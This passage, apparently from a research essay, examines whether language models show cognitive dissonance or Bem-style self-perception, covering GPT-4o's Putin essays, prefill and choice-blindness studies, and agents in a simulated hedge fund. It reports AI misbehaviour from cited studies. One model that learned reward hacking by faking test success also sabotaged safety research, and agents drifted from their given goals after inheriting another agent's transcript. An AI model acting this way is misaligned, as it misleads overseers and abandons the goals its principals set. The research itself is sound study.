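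The researchers then announced an unrelated task and asked GPT-4o for its true perceptions of Putin, telling it not to base them on the earlier task. It rated his leadership, his effect on Russia, his economic policies and his vision on scales from 1 to 7. They asked each question in a separate copy of the conversation, so no rating could influence another. GPT-4o rated Putin higher after praising him than after writing about the normal distribution (*d* = 2.2), and lower after criticising him (*d* = 1.8).

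The second experiment had 900 conversations, 150 for each of six versions. Half repeated the first experiment. In the rest, the researchers told GPT-4o which essay to write and said that they insisted. GPT-4o's ratings varied from day to day and between accounts, so the researchers ran all six versions on the same day and from the same account.

The next table gives the combined ratings on a scale where 0 is the average of all 900 conversations and 1 is one standard deviation. The shifts are differences from the matching conversations about the normal distribution.

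| Essay | Instruction | Average rating of Putin | Shift from control | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For Putin | Ordered | 0.85 | +0.95 | 2.0 |
| For Putin | Free to choose | 1.24 | +1.24 | 2.7 |
| Against Putin | Ordered | −0.91 | −0.81 | 1.4 |
| Against Putin | Free to choose | −1.08 | −1.09 | 1.8 |

The shift was about a third larger in both directions when GPT-4o had a choice, so about three-quarters of that larger shift remained when the model had none.

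Lehr and colleagues call these effects enormous by human standards, but Cohen's *d* is a misleading way to compare GPT-4o with people. Asking one model the same question 150 times is more like asking one person 150 times than like asking 150 people. The answers vary less, so the same shift gives a larger *d*. In an early pilot, GPT-4o gave Putin's leadership an average of 5.1 out of 7 after it chose to praise him and 2.1 after it chose to criticise him. Dividing that 3-point gap by a spread of less than half a point gives a *d* of 7.9. In the tuition study, the students' answers had a spread of nearly 2 points on an only slightly longer scale.

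The shifts were still considerable when measured in points on the rating scale. According to Harvard's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?*, GPT-4o rated Putin's leadership 1.5 points higher after choosing to write in his favour than after choosing to write against him. The researchers got similar results with essays about Xi Jinping and Abdel Fattah el-Sisi.

GPT-4o might have written better essays when it had a choice, and the better arguments might then have influenced its ratings more. To check, the researchers had Claude 3.5 rate all 600 essays about Putin for clarity, how favourable they were, the author's apparent opinion of Putin, and how satisfying they would be to a reader who agreed. They had planned to ask about persuasiveness, but Claude kept refusing to call the favourable essays persuasive.

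Allowing for these ratings reduced the estimated effect of choice by only about 6%. The critical essays GPT-4o chose to write were also slightly milder than those it was told to write, but they were followed by harsher ratings. So differences in how strongly the essays argued probably don't explain the result. The check can't rule out subtler differences, partly because Claude gave nearly every essay an almost perfect score for clarity.

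The researchers also ran 12 pilots. Most supported the main result, but a few with weaker instructions or other problems supported it less clearly. In the first pilot, choice increased the effect of critical essays but not of favourable ones. In the second, GPT-4o already rated Putin as fairly visionary, at about 5.8 out of 7 on average. Writing a favourable essay raised this only to 5.9 or 6.0, while writing a critical one lowered it to 5.3 when GPT-4o was told which essay to write and 4.9 when it had a choice. This fits dissonance theory rather well, because only the critical essay went against the existing opinion. It also fits the explanation that an essay adds little new information when it agrees with what the model would have said anyway.

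### From choice to a self

Lehr and colleagues accept that text prediction could explain part of the result, since a page of praise for Putin is likely to be followed by more praise. But they argue that this "context window effect" should be the same whether GPT-4o chose which essay to write or was told which one to write. They say choice matters in people because people see themselves as agents who are responsible for what they do. Since choice also affected GPT-4o's ratings, they conclude that GPT-4o has developed a functional analogue of a human self. They don't claim that it is conscious, and they describe the effect as a kind of mimicry.

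This argument works only if the two sets of instructions differ solely in the choice they offer, but they also differ in tone and wording. One version politely explains which essays the researchers need and asks for an essay on either side. The other uses the word "must", names the required side several times and ends with "I insist". Any of these differences might affect a later rating. A better comparison would keep the tone and the number of times a side is named the same, and include both a polite order and an insistent offer of a choice.

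The insistent wording could, for example, make GPT-4o more cautious or make its essay look more like a performance. Sycophancy, though, is an unlikely explanation for the extra effect of choice. A user who insists on praise for Putin seems more likely to admire him than one who only needs more favourable essays, so a model trying to please the user should have shifted more when given no choice.

The argument also assumes that text prediction would ignore choice, which seems to me its weakest point.

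Text about people contains many clues about why they did things, and a good predictor has to use them. Praise from a politician's speechwriter is weaker evidence of the writer's own opinion than the same words from someone who volunteered them.

Suppose a writer is equally likely to admire Putin or to dislike him. When the researchers offer a choice but ask for favourable essays, suppose 80% of admirers and 40% of critics write one. The probability that the author of a favourable essay is an admirer is then

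(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 0.67.

If everyone has to write a favourable essay, the probability stays at 0.5. A program that predicts the writer's later ratings should therefore predict higher ones after a freely chosen essay than after a required one. This prediction requires information about how people behave, but it doesn't require the program to have a self.

This calculation can't explain the whole result, because it predicts no shift when GPT-4o writes under orders. The large shift that still occurred in that case must have another source, such as the essay's tone and arguments. Together, the two effects would produce a large shift that grows somewhat with choice, which is what happened. However, the experiment didn't measure them separately, so this is only a possible explanation.

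The claim about people also has problems. Lehr and colleagues describe a change of opinion under orders as unusual in humans, but the students in the tuition study changed their opinions just as much when the experimenter told them to write as when they had a choice. GPT-4o also shifted under orders, so it resembles those students more than the people in the older literature. Unlike the students, it shifted by a different amount when given a choice. But if choice has little effect on people's opinions in this kind of experiment, its effect on GPT-4o is poor evidence of a humanlike self.

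Finally, dissonance requires an opinion for the essay to conflict with. The researchers didn't ask GPT-4o for its opinion of Putin before it wrote the essay, so they inferred that opinion from the control conversations. In the pilot on leadership, the control average was almost exactly 4, or "neither good nor bad". Someone with no firm view of Putin has less reason to feel uncomfortable after writing about him, whichever side they take.

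### An essay by somebody else

If the shift comes from dissonance, it should depend on GPT-4o having written the essay. Cummins and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant* and found that an essay's tone affected GPT-4o's ratings regardless of who had written it. They also argue that apparently irrelevant details of a prompt can greatly change a model's answers, so an effect of choice doesn't require anything like a self.

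The authorship result is mainly relevant to the shift that remained when GPT-4o was ordered to write the essay. If a stranger's essay has the same effect, self-justification isn't needed to explain that shift. But the result doesn't explain why the shift was larger when GPT-4o had a choice. To find out, researchers would have to vary authorship and choice together, for example by showing GPT-4o an essay that another writer had either chosen or been ordered to write. If the other writer's freedom mattered just as much, the effect of choice would come from how the model interprets authors in general.

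In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) say that new data invalidate the evidence about authorship. They also deny treating GPT-4o as human, saying they claimed only that it mimics human dissonance. This describes their caveats fairly, but their original paper also claimed a "motivational drive toward cognitive consistency", which goes further than mimicry.

Even a clear effect of authorship could be due to where the essay appears in the conversation. A model's own essay normally appears in an assistant turn and somebody else's in a user turn, and Tsui found that the same mistake has different effects depending on the turn. To isolate authorship, an experimenter would also have to put a stranger's essay in the assistant turn and the model's own essay in the user turn. If ratings depended on the turn and not the true author, the continuation account would explain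 the result at least as well as dissonance.

### When the experiment is in the training data

GPT-4o's training text almost certainly included many descriptions of induced compliance, because introductory psychology courses cover the experiment. In most of those descriptions, people change their opinions more when they have a choice. A model could reproduce that result by matching the experiment to those descriptions, even if the result is unreliable in people.

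In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) tested how much recognition matters in other classic experiments. Some prompts named the experiment, while others presented the same task as routine. Bose also compared familiar versions of each task with versions built from invented material, which a model is less likely to have seen in training.

The clearest result came from Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which several people give the same obviously wrong answer about the length of a line before the participant answers. gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, never followed the group when the prompt didn't name the experiment, but did so 83.3% of the time when it was named. In some of these replies, the model gave the correct length and then explained that it was going along with the consensus. When invented strings of symbols replaced the lines and the prompt still named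 the experiment, the model followed the group 39.2% of the time.

Two Llama models almost never conformed, whether or not the prompt named the experiment. But when the prompt named it and also described the model as warm and cooperative, Llama 3.3 70B conformed 46.2% of the time with the familiar lines and 3.8% with the invented symbols. This difference suggests that the model was partly recalling a specific experiment, but the comparison is less certain because the Llama models also made more errors on the symbols when they answered alone.

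The results were different for other effects. People usually prefer a safe option when a choice is about gains and a gamble when it is about losses. In gpt-oss-120B, this difference was close to zero when the prompt didn't name the experiment, large when it did, and larger still with invented scenarios. So the model wasn't just repeating a memorised figure, though it could have learned in general what such experiments are supposed to show. It showed no tendency to continue failing projects because of money already spent, with any of the prompts.

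Bose did not run an induced-compliance experiment, so these results bear on the Putin essays only indirectly. Lehr and colleagues did not name their experiment, and there was no effect in the conformity test when the experiment was unnamed. This is slight evidence against the explanation that GPT-4o recognised the experiment. But Lehr and colleagues' offer of a choice closely follows the standard wording used with people, and GPT-4o might recognise it without a label.

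A test could use an invented leader, an unfamiliar task and a new way of offering a choice. Researchers could also put a false description of the literature in the prompt, stating that people change their opinions more when given orders than when given a choice. If the effect of choice then reversed, the model would be following what it had read about the experiment.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models need testing too. In *AI Through the Human Lens*, Kundu and Goswami (2025) gave several commercial and open models a different test of cognitive dissonance and reported that the models contradicted themselves. But contradiction is only the starting point of Festinger's theory, and evidence for dissonance would have to show that a conflict between an act and an opinion caused the opinion to change.

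### Programming the theory into a model

Researchers can also build dissonance into a system and see what it does. In *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*, Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemma 2 play participants in classic experiments. Each character had its own background and memories, and a separate part of the software ran the laboratory and decided what happened next.

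For the version based on Festinger, the researchers turned the theory into a series of questions. The model first summarised the character's situation, then listed relevant attitudes and beliefs and looked for conflicts between them. If it found an important conflict, the software recorded that the character felt discomfort. The model then proposed three ways to resolve the conflict, such as changing an attitude or planning a new action, chose the most plausible and added it to the character's memories. In one example, a character, Priya, has just finished turning pegs and is offered $5 to tell the next participant that the task was enjoyable.

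The researchers built two other versions, one based on Elliot Aronson's theory that dissonance arises when people's actions threaten their view of themselves as competent and moral, and one based on Bem's self-perception theory. All three versions reproduced the expected attitude changes in three classic experiments, including the one with the boring tasks. Gemma 2 without the added steps showed no attitude change in any of the experiments.

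This last result makes it less likely that dissonance-like behaviour appears in every language model that plays a person in such an experiment. It doesn't necessarily count against the continuation account, because a good predictor might not expect Priya to change her mind. Her memories show that she found the task dull and was offered money to say otherwise, so the most likely continuation may be that she still finds it dull. GPT-4o's essays contained no such record of a contrary opinion. The two studies also differ in their models and tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive.

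Since the three theories produced the same main results, matching human behaviour in these experiments can't show which theory is right. The researchers also had to adjust the simulations by hand to get stable results. At first, every character waited in the same café before the experiment, but this didn't suit some characters' personalities or needs, so it made them uncomfortable and created dissonance unrelated to the experiment. The researchers then let each character start somewhere that suited it. Matyas and colleagues regard such adjustments as useful because they expose assumptions that the original theories left out. The adjustments also mean that the simulations show what the theories can produce, not what a model does by default.

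### Dissonance without known discomfort

In the simulation, discomfort was a sentence in a character's record, and the software could use it to trigger a change of attitude whether or not anything felt uncomfortable. This suggests a way to apply Festinger's theory to a language model without assuming that the model has feelings. In the theory, discomfort arises when an act conflicts with an opinion, causes a change that reduces the conflict, and then fades. An internal state that did all this in a model would be functionally equivalent to dissonance.

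A change in ratings alone doesn't show that such a state exists. In studies of people, researchers have tried to separate discomfort from its effects. In 1974, Zanna and Cooper reported that people changed their attitudes less when they could blame their discomfort on a pill, although the study had only about ten people per condition. The tuition study measured discomfort directly and found more of it in students who had argued against their own view, but it found no sign that the discomfort changed their opinions.

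With an open model, researchers could test more directly whether a state like dissonance causes the shift in ratings. They could first ask for the model's opinion on each topic in many separate conversations, then have it write essays for and against that opinion, and look for a direction in its activations that distinguishes the two cases across topics. Removing this direction, as Armstrong did with the direction for Yes and No, should make the shift smaller if the state causes it. The state should also be stronger after an essay the model chose to write than after one it was told to write, and weaker once the model has changed its rating.

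Taking the same measurements on essays by other people would show whether the state is related to the model's own acts. A model has to represent disagreement between texts just to understand an argument, and that representation might respond equally when a stranger contradicts themselves. If removing the state left the shift in ratings unchanged, discomfort would not be needed to explain the shift, and the essay's tone and arguments would be the likelier cause. If removing it stopped the shift only when the model had argued against its own view, Festinger's theory would explain something that text prediction alone does not, though whether the model felt anything would still be an open question.

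## Self-perception: inferring attitudes from one's own behaviour

Discomfort may not be needed to explain people's behaviour in these experiments either. In *Self-Perception: An Alternative Interpretation of Cognitive Dissonance Phenomena* (1967), the social psychologist Daryl Bem argued that people infer their attitudes from what they have done, as a bystander would. In one of his examples, someone asked whether they like brown bread replies that they must, because they are always eating it.

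In 1972, Bem restated the theory that people come to know their attitudes and feelings partly by inferring them from their own behaviour and its circumstances. He argued that when their inner cues are weak or ambiguous, people are "functionally in the same position as an outside observer" and can rely only on outward evidence (quoted in Greenwald, 1975, *On the Inconclusiveness of "Crucial" Cognitive Tests of Dissonance Versus Self-Perception Theories*).

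The circumstances of an act affect what it reveals about a person's attitude. Someone who praises a dull task for $1 probably liked it a little, since a dollar is hardly a reason to lie, whereas the same praise for $20 reveals almost nothing about whether they liked it. Bem's theory therefore predicts, as Festinger's does, that a small payment will change opinions more than a large one.

A person's behaviour changes their view of their own attitude more when their inner cues are weak. Suppose an act is twice as likely from someone who likes a thing as from someone who dislikes it. After acting, a person with no inner evidence either way becomes 67% sure of liking the thing, while a person who was 99% sure of disliking it is still 98% sure of disliking it.

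### Asking the bystanders

If people in dissonance experiments reason like observers, real observers should be able to predict their answers. Bem played 75 students a recording about a man who had done the spool and peg tasks from Festinger and Carlsmith's experiment. One group heard that he then accepted $1 to tell the next participant the tasks were fun, another heard that he accepted $20, and a third heard nothing about a lie. All the students estimated how he would rate the tasks on a scale from −5 to +5.

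| Average rating | No lie | Lie for $1 | Lie for $20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original participants | −0.45 | +1.35 | −0.05 |
| Bem's observers | −1.56 | +0.52 | −1.96 |

The observers thought the tasks were duller than the participants did, but they also gave the highest rating to the man who lied for $1. The observers had not lied, so they had no dissonance to reduce.

This shows that inference could produce the result, but not that it did. A bystander can predict that someone who skipped lunch will be hungry, but that person doesn't infer their hunger from the missed meal. The observers also knew less than the participants, who had sat through the tasks and presumably formed an opinion of them. Bem and McConnell answered this objection in 1970 with evidence that people who had written against their own view tended to misremember their original view as the same as their current one.

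*Attitude change and attitude attribution* reports a 1973 test in which observers watched the events instead of hearing about them. Each observer saw one participant do a dull task and then act insincerely about it. Payment affected the observers' estimates in very nearly the same way as it affected the participants' own ratings. But the observers thought participants with a free choice had enjoyed the task least, whereas Bem's theory predicts the opposite.

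Greenwald points out that, for Bem, a mismatch like this has no bearing on whether the theory is valid, because the observers may not have had the cues that the participants used. That is a fair point about any single experiment, but it means that observers' results can support the theory and never count against it.

### A pill to blame

Two teams tested the theories against each other by reminding some people of their original opinion. A reminder should make it more uncomfortable to write an essay against that opinion, so Festinger's dissonance theory seems to predict more attitude change. It should also strengthen people's inner cue to their attitude, so Bem's self-perception theory seems to predict less. One team's results were closer to Bem's prediction and the other's to Festinger's.

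Greenwald argued that either theory could have predicted either result. A supporter of dissonance theory could say that a clear opinion is harder to change, while a supporter of self-perception could say that acting against a well-known opinion is especially revealing. Greenwald's example is a priest, long known for opposing abortion, who marches with a sign in favour of it. Observers may think he supports it more strongly than the other marchers do. Greenwald concluded that researchers can't use reported opinions to decide between the theories, though he thought they might be able to use physical signs of arousal.

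Zanna and Cooper (1974), in *Dissonance and the pill*, had already tried to detect the arousal indirectly. They gave 77 male first-year students a pill in what seemed to be a separate experiment, then asked them to write essays against their own views, giving them either a lot of choice about it or very little. Some students expected the pill to make them tense, some expected it to relax them, and the rest expected no side effects.

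When students expected no side effects, those with more choice changed their opinions more. This difference nearly disappeared among students who expected to feel tense and grew among those who expected to feel relaxed.

Dissonance theory explains this well, because students who could blame their tension on the pill had no need to relieve it by changing their minds. Self-perception theory explains it less well. If people use tension as a cue to their attitudes at all, feeling tense while writing should suggest to them that they disagree with the essay. Students who blamed the pill had less reason to infer disagreement, so their opinions should have moved further towards the essay, but they moved less.

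Fazio, Zanna and Cooper (1977), in *Dissonance and self-perception*, proposed that each theory explains a different kind of act. They distinguished positions a person finds acceptable from those the person rejects. Someone who wants slightly cheaper buses might also accept much cheaper ones but object to free ones. Fazio and colleagues had people endorse a position of one kind or the other, and gave some of them something external to blame for any tension.

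People who endorsed a position they rejected, and who could blame their discomfort on something else, changed their attitudes no more than people who had little choice about endorsing it. People who endorsed a position they found acceptable did change their attitudes, even when they had something else to blame for any discomfort. So discomfort seemed to cause the change when the act was far from a person's view, while inference from their own behaviour seemed to cause it when the act was close.

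Ronis and Greenwald disputed this division, and its proponents replied in *On the relationship of data to theory* (1979) that neither theory alone could explain all the results. A more serious problem is that both experiments measure how discomfort alters the effect of choice, but 39 laboratories later repeated the essay experiment and found no effect of choice. The pill study was also small. The division is a sensible hypothesis, but the evidence for it is much weaker than its prominence in the literature suggests.

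If this account is right, self-perception fits GPT-4o's essays on Putin better than dissonance does, because the model's initial rating was almost exactly neutral in at least one pilot.

### A model as its own observer

Bem's theory seems to fit chat models well, because they have a complete record of their earlier answers but no memory of producing them. If the software has dropped a model's reasoning, the model has to judge those answers much as a stranger would.

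The theory is also simple to implement. In the version that Matyas and colleagues based on Bem, each simulated character asked itself three questions before acting. This version didn't need the search for conflicts that the Festinger version required.

Self-perception closely resembles the continuation account, in which a model treats earlier words as evidence about a hidden speaker, but it specifies that the model infers its own attitude or character. Suppose a model gives the latitude of a town as 25.3. That is evidence about the town, and it shouldn't affect how the model talks about music. But if the model sneers at a beginner's question about music and infers from this that it is a scornful sort of assistant, it should be scornful about geography too.

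The inference should also weaken when the circumstances explain the act. If the user had asked the assistant to play a sneering music critic, the sneer would reveal little about the assistant, whose tone should return to normal when the user drops the request. GPT-4o's ratings shifted more when it could choose which essay to write, which fits this prediction, but they also shifted a lot when it was told which essay to write, which does not.

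A good predictor of dialogue would make both inferences about any character, so neither prediction is unique to self-perception. A distinctive sign of self-perception would be that the model responds differently to its own acts than to somebody else's. Wang and Koch (2026) tested this in *Beyond Sycophancy* with 78 moral dilemmas, such as whether to break a promise to prevent serious harm. Each of eight models first answered on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers then presented the dilemma again with a position the model had not preferred, and said it was the previous answer of the model itself, the user or another AI.

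The researchers counted how often the model then gave the planted position more probability than its original answer. GPT-4o did so 91% of the time when the position was supposedly its own, 44% when it was the user's and 17% when it was another AI's. The order was the same in DeepSeek-V3.2, at 80%, 61% and 49%. The word "your" was responsible for much of the difference. When they removed it but kept the rest of the sentence, GPT-4o's figure fell from 81% to 13% on a smaller set of dilemmas.

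This is some of the best evidence that a label of ownership matters. However, "your previous answer was 2" may also be a hint that the user expects consistency. The continuation account also predicts a similar order, for the same reason as with the planted opinions that Nam and colleagues studied.

The effect was much weaker in newer models. GPT-5.4 switched to its supposed earlier answer 12% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 19% of the time. This is hard to explain by stronger inner cues, because GPT-4o switched almost every time despite being one of the models most certain of its original answers. Either high probability on an answer is a poor measure of an inner cue, or these models weren't weighing the cue against the record in the way Bem's theory requires.

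Wang and Koch also report that seven of the eight models kept an adopted position 26% to 47% of the time after reading an argument for their original one. They interpret this as a form of commitment. But they made each challenge in a separate call that restated the planted position, and they included only cases where that statement had already led the model to adopt the position once. A model could keep the position just by responding to the same statement in the same way.

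### How weak are the inner cues?

A model reading its own transcript can use both the words and the internal states it computes from them. The text and the model's weights fully determine those states, but a reader with different weights couldn't recover them from the text. In that limited sense they are private, like a person's feelings.

Claude disowned the word "bread" but accepted it once the researchers had inserted the matching internal pattern, which shows that a model's internal state can affect whether it accepts a word as its own. According to Lindsey, a model asked whether it meant to say a word could work out afresh what it would have said, or it could check its state from just before the word appeared. Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, the pattern made the model accept the word only if the researchers inserted it before the reply, and not while the user was asking about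 the word. So the model was using its earlier state and not just responding to a concept that happened to be active.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed this most strongly, though Lindsey calls such abilities highly unreliable. When Claude accepted a planted word, it also invented a reason for having thought of it. It seems to have used an internal cue to decide whether it had meant the word, then guessed at the reason, as an outside observer would have to.

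The cue may be crude. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, used large open models to repeat Lindsey's work on inserted concepts. The models could detect that something unusual had happened even when they couldn't reliably identify the concept, and their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete concepts. A signal like that could make a model less likely to treat an answer as its own, but it wouldn't reveal the model's actual attitude.

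G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, studied when a model uses its inner cues. They asked Llama-3.1-70B to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, but started its reply with "Haggis is". The model usually said yes when asked afterwards whether someone had prefilled its answer. They then replaced the internal states it had stored while reading the question with states from a conversation in which the user had asked about haggis. The transcript didn't change, but the model stopped reporting a prefill. This worked in all five topics where the model had reliably detected short prefills. The opposite swap could make the model disown an answer it had chosen freely.

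The swap worked even when the researchers made it after the model had finished its answer. The model must therefore compare its stored intention with its words when it has to judge them. Nobody asks for that judgement in an ordinary conversation, so a model may treat its transcript as an observer would even when it has usable inner cues.

### Preferences that survive a planted answer

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, compared what models report about a planted answer with what they do next. The researchers asked about everyday preferences, such as independent versus blockbuster games, and kept only questions that a model answered the same way in seven wordings. They then planted text favouring the other option either in the model's reasoning, at the start of its reply, or in an earlier turn.

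When asked directly, Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9% to 35% of these insertions, depending on where they were, and never mistook its own text for an insertion. It returned to its usual preference in 48.6% of cases where reasoning was planted, often without identifying the text as foreign. Across all the models, the rate of detecting insertions was almost uncorrelated with the rate of resisting them (a correlation of 0.08).

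Detection and resistance depended on different features of the text. Rewriting planted reasoning in another model's style made Anthropic's models much more likely to detect it, but not consistently more likely to resist it. Resistance was much higher when the text opposed the model's preference. This is partly built into the measure, because resisting text that agrees with the model would mean abandoning its own preference.

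The inner cues here should have been strong, since the researchers had selected stable preferences. Bem's theory predicts that a planted answer will have little influence when inner cues are strong, and Claude did often ignore it. But the planted reasoning still prevailed about half the time. Self-perception theory can explain both results if the cues were only moderately strong, but Greenwald criticised the theory for this kind of flexibility.

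Models also use outward evidence to decide whether they wrote something. In records of software tasks, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to claim work as their own if it had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.5 cited hidden formatting tags, left in some messages by the testing software, as a reason for disowning the text. Any careful reader could make these inferences. When the researchers simply asked models to continue a conversation in which a turn had been replaced, almost none mentioned the replacement.

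### Reasons for a choice nobody made

People can fail to notice when someone misreports their choice. In the original choice-blindness experiments, researchers asked people which of two faces they preferred and then secretly swapped the photographs. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many gave detailed reasons for choosing a face they had rejected. Similarly, Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, found that 50 people choosing between pairs of chatbot replies noticed only 9% of the swaps.

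In a pilot with DeepSeek-V3, Wu let the model choose between two replies, A and B, and explain its choice, then calmly thanked it for choosing the other one. The model objected in 99 of 100 cases. In the remaining case, it chose B and called A "unhelpful and repetitive". When Wu then thanked it for choosing A, it praised A as focused and clear and said that B introduced a confusing tangent.

The one failure and the 99 successes are both easy to overinterpret. The model could read its actual choice a few lines earlier, so it didn't need introspection to catch the mistake. People in the swap experiments had no such record.

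The main experiment tested 15 models. Nine accepted a false report no more than 1.5% of the time, and the other six did so 4.1% to 33.0% of the time. Wu then had the models give only the letter of the option they chose, without reasons. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Acceptance rose significantly in only four models and fell in one, although the paper's abstract presents DeepSeek-R1's jump as the general result. Six models caught nearly all the false reports with or without their reasons.

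Models were also more likely to accept a false report when their original preference was weak, as Bem's second postulate predicts. Politeness could produce the same pattern, because a model with a weak preference may not correct a friendly user. Wu's control used the same friendly wording but reported the correct choice. It rules out a general effect of being asked again, but it can't show whether a model that accepts a false report believes it or is only complying. Compliance is a serious possibility, because when users openly pressed models to change a choice, the median model did so 91.4% of the time.

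### Whose character is it?

Self-perception requires a self for the model to draw conclusions about. G. and Lindsey describe one candidate, which Marks and colleagues at Anthropic set out in 2026. In this account, a base model can simulate any character in its training text, and later training selects one, the assistant. The account also holds that the model has no special attachment to that character.

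If so, a transcript is evidence about what sort of assistant is speaking, and self-perception would be a special case of the continuation account.

G. and Lindsey think further training may change the model's relationship to its character. They had five chat models read their own and each other's replies to the same prompts. Every model was more certain of the next token when reading its own replies, even when all five were playing a pirate or a scientist. The base version of Llama-3.1-70B showed no such difference. Among chat models, the effect was nearly absent at about 2 billion parameters and largest at about 70 billion.

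So these models respond to something more specific than the character, since pirate text written by another model didn't have the same effect as their own. A model's own words are more predictable to it, and predictable text makes even a base model more certain of what follows, which may be enough to explain the difference. Greater certainty about the next word also doesn't show that the model treats its own text as better evidence of what it is like.

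### Permission to cheat

A training method called inoculation prompting offers a parallel to Bem's point about circumstances. In reinforcement learning, a model can learn to cheat, for example by making a program's tests report success without solving the problem. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic found in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) that a model which learned to cheat also behaved badly in other settings, including by sabotaging safety research. When they changed the training instructions to say that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its other bad behaviour fell by 75% to 90%.

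Permission seems to make cheating weaker evidence of an assistant's character, much as the $20 payment made behaviour weaker evidence of attitude for Bem's observers. An assistant that cheats against its instructions is probably dishonest in other ways, but if it has permission, it may just be doing as it was told. On the persona account, training on forbidden cheating would therefore select a worse character than training on permitted cheating.

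The parallel is weak in places, though. In Bem's theory, a person looks back on an act and infers an attitude from it. Training adjusts the weights to make rewarded outputs more likely, and no step requires the model to review its past outputs and judge itself. The person also learns about dispositions they already have, whereas training changes the model's dispositions.

The method also works on traits that need no excuse, such as speaking Spanish. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a model on replies that were all in Spanish and all in capitals, with an instruction saying that it always spoke Spanish. Without the instruction, the trained model answered in English, in capitals. A simpler explanation is that the instruction already made Spanish likely, so training put little pressure on the model to make it a general habit. That could also explain much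 of the result with cheating.

Self-perception theory also makes a prediction about a single conversation, where the model's weights stay fixed. Suppose a model reads a transcript in which it cheated on a programming task. The cheating is identical in every version of the transcript, but the user allowed it in some and forbade it in others. The user then sets an unrelated task without mentioning the earlier rules. If the model infers its character from its acts, it should behave worse after forbidden cheating than after permitted cheating. If it merely continues its earlier pattern of behaviour, permission should make little difference.

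## Agents that act on their own transcripts

An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a web browser or a trading account. At each step, the model writes an action, and software carries it out and adds the result to the context. The model then rereads the whole context before choosing its next action. An agent that takes 40 steps reads the record of its first step 39 times.

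Suppose an agent makes a mistake in the first of 40 steps, and has a 2% chance of building on it each of the 39 times it rereads that step. The chance that it does so at least once is 1 − 0.98³⁹, or about 55%. Rereading also gives the agent many chances to notice the mistake, so a long task won't necessarily go wrong. But an influence too weak to measure in a two-turn conversation could matter a good deal over 40 steps.

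Unlike answers in a chat, an agent's steps also change things outside the text. An agent that buys the wrong shares, for example, still owns them at the next step. If it keeps them, it may be deferring to its transcript, or it may keep them only because selling takes an extra action.

### What each account predicts

The table shows what should happen to an earlier step's pull, meaning how strongly it draws later steps in the same direction. "Commitment" means a bond to one's own acts, as Kiesler uses the term.

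| Change | Continuation | Commitment | Dissonance | Self-perception | Do the accounts differ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) The step moves out of the assistant turn | Less pull | Less pull | Less pull | Less pull | No |
| (b) A label credits the step to another model | Somewhat less pull | Much less pull | Much less pull | Much less pull | Only in degree |
| (c) The agent chose the step freely instead of following an order | More pull | More pull | More pull, if the step went against the agent's view | More pull | Hardly |
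| (d) The step conflicts with the agent's stated goal | More steps against the goal, whatever the agent says its goal is | The agent sticks to the step as it would to any other | The agent plays down the goal or the conflict, or undoes the step | The agent infers that it cares less about the goal, unless its view of the goal is firm | Yes, in what the agent writes about its goal |
| (e) The agent reasons before acting | Less pull if the reasoning starts afresh, but not if it builds on the record | Little change, or a firmer defence of the step | More excuses for the step | Less pull if reasoning gives the agent a clearer view of its own | Partly, but continuation and self-perception agree |

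Moving a step out of the assistant turn can't distinguish between the accounts. Comparing free choices with orders is hardly better, for the same reason as with GPT-4o's essays on Putin: a good predictor would also get less information from an act done under orders than from a free one.

Changing the label is more useful, provided the step stays in the assistant turn with the same wording. If the step kept nearly all its influence under another model's name, no account based on ownership could explain that. If it lost its influence, the continuation account could still be right, because the new label might make the step seem less reliable, as the warning in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment may have done.

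Introducing a conflict with the goal is the most revealing change, because the accounts differ on both what the agent will write and what it will do.

### Taking over from a weaker agent

Goal drift is an agent's tendency to depart from the goal it was given. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) measured it in a simulated hedge fund that Arike and colleagues had built a year earlier. The system prompt told the agent either to maximise profit or to minimise emissions, and the available shares made it impossible to do both. The agent received accurate market data and could look up companies' emissions. It also received messages urging it toward the other goal, such as a letter about heavy metals in the groundwater near the fund's facilities.

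The drift score at each step was

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in shares that suit the goal − money in shares that don't) / total budget,

which is 0 when the whole budget is in suitable shares and 1 when it is all in unsuitable ones.

In the first test, agents had to maximise profit for 30 steps under this pressure. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, drifted. The newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, showed no drift apart from small fluctuations.

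Menon and colleagues then took one run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, gave its 30 steps to each newer model as if they were that model's own history, and let it continue for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and the version of Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning generally drifted further. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually seemed to recognise the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to that goal.

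The newer models had resisted the same kind of messages for 30 steps, so the messages can't explain the drift by themselves. But along with GPT-4o-mini's actions, the newer models inherited its portfolio. They probably also read some praise for its drift, because the simulation praised agents for changing direction when they drifted.

The inherited portfolio seems to matter. In another experiment, the system prompt told agents to minimise emissions for 32 steps and then switch to maximising profit once they passed a stated threshold. GPT-4o-mini ran those 32 steps and ten more before a newer model took over. Most of the newer models put each quarter's new money into profitable shares but kept the green shares that GPT-4o-mini had bought. An agent that did this would still score 0.5 when the new money equalled the old. Only GPT-5.1 consistently reached a score of zero within ten steps. When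 the first phase lasted only 16 steps, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning did too.

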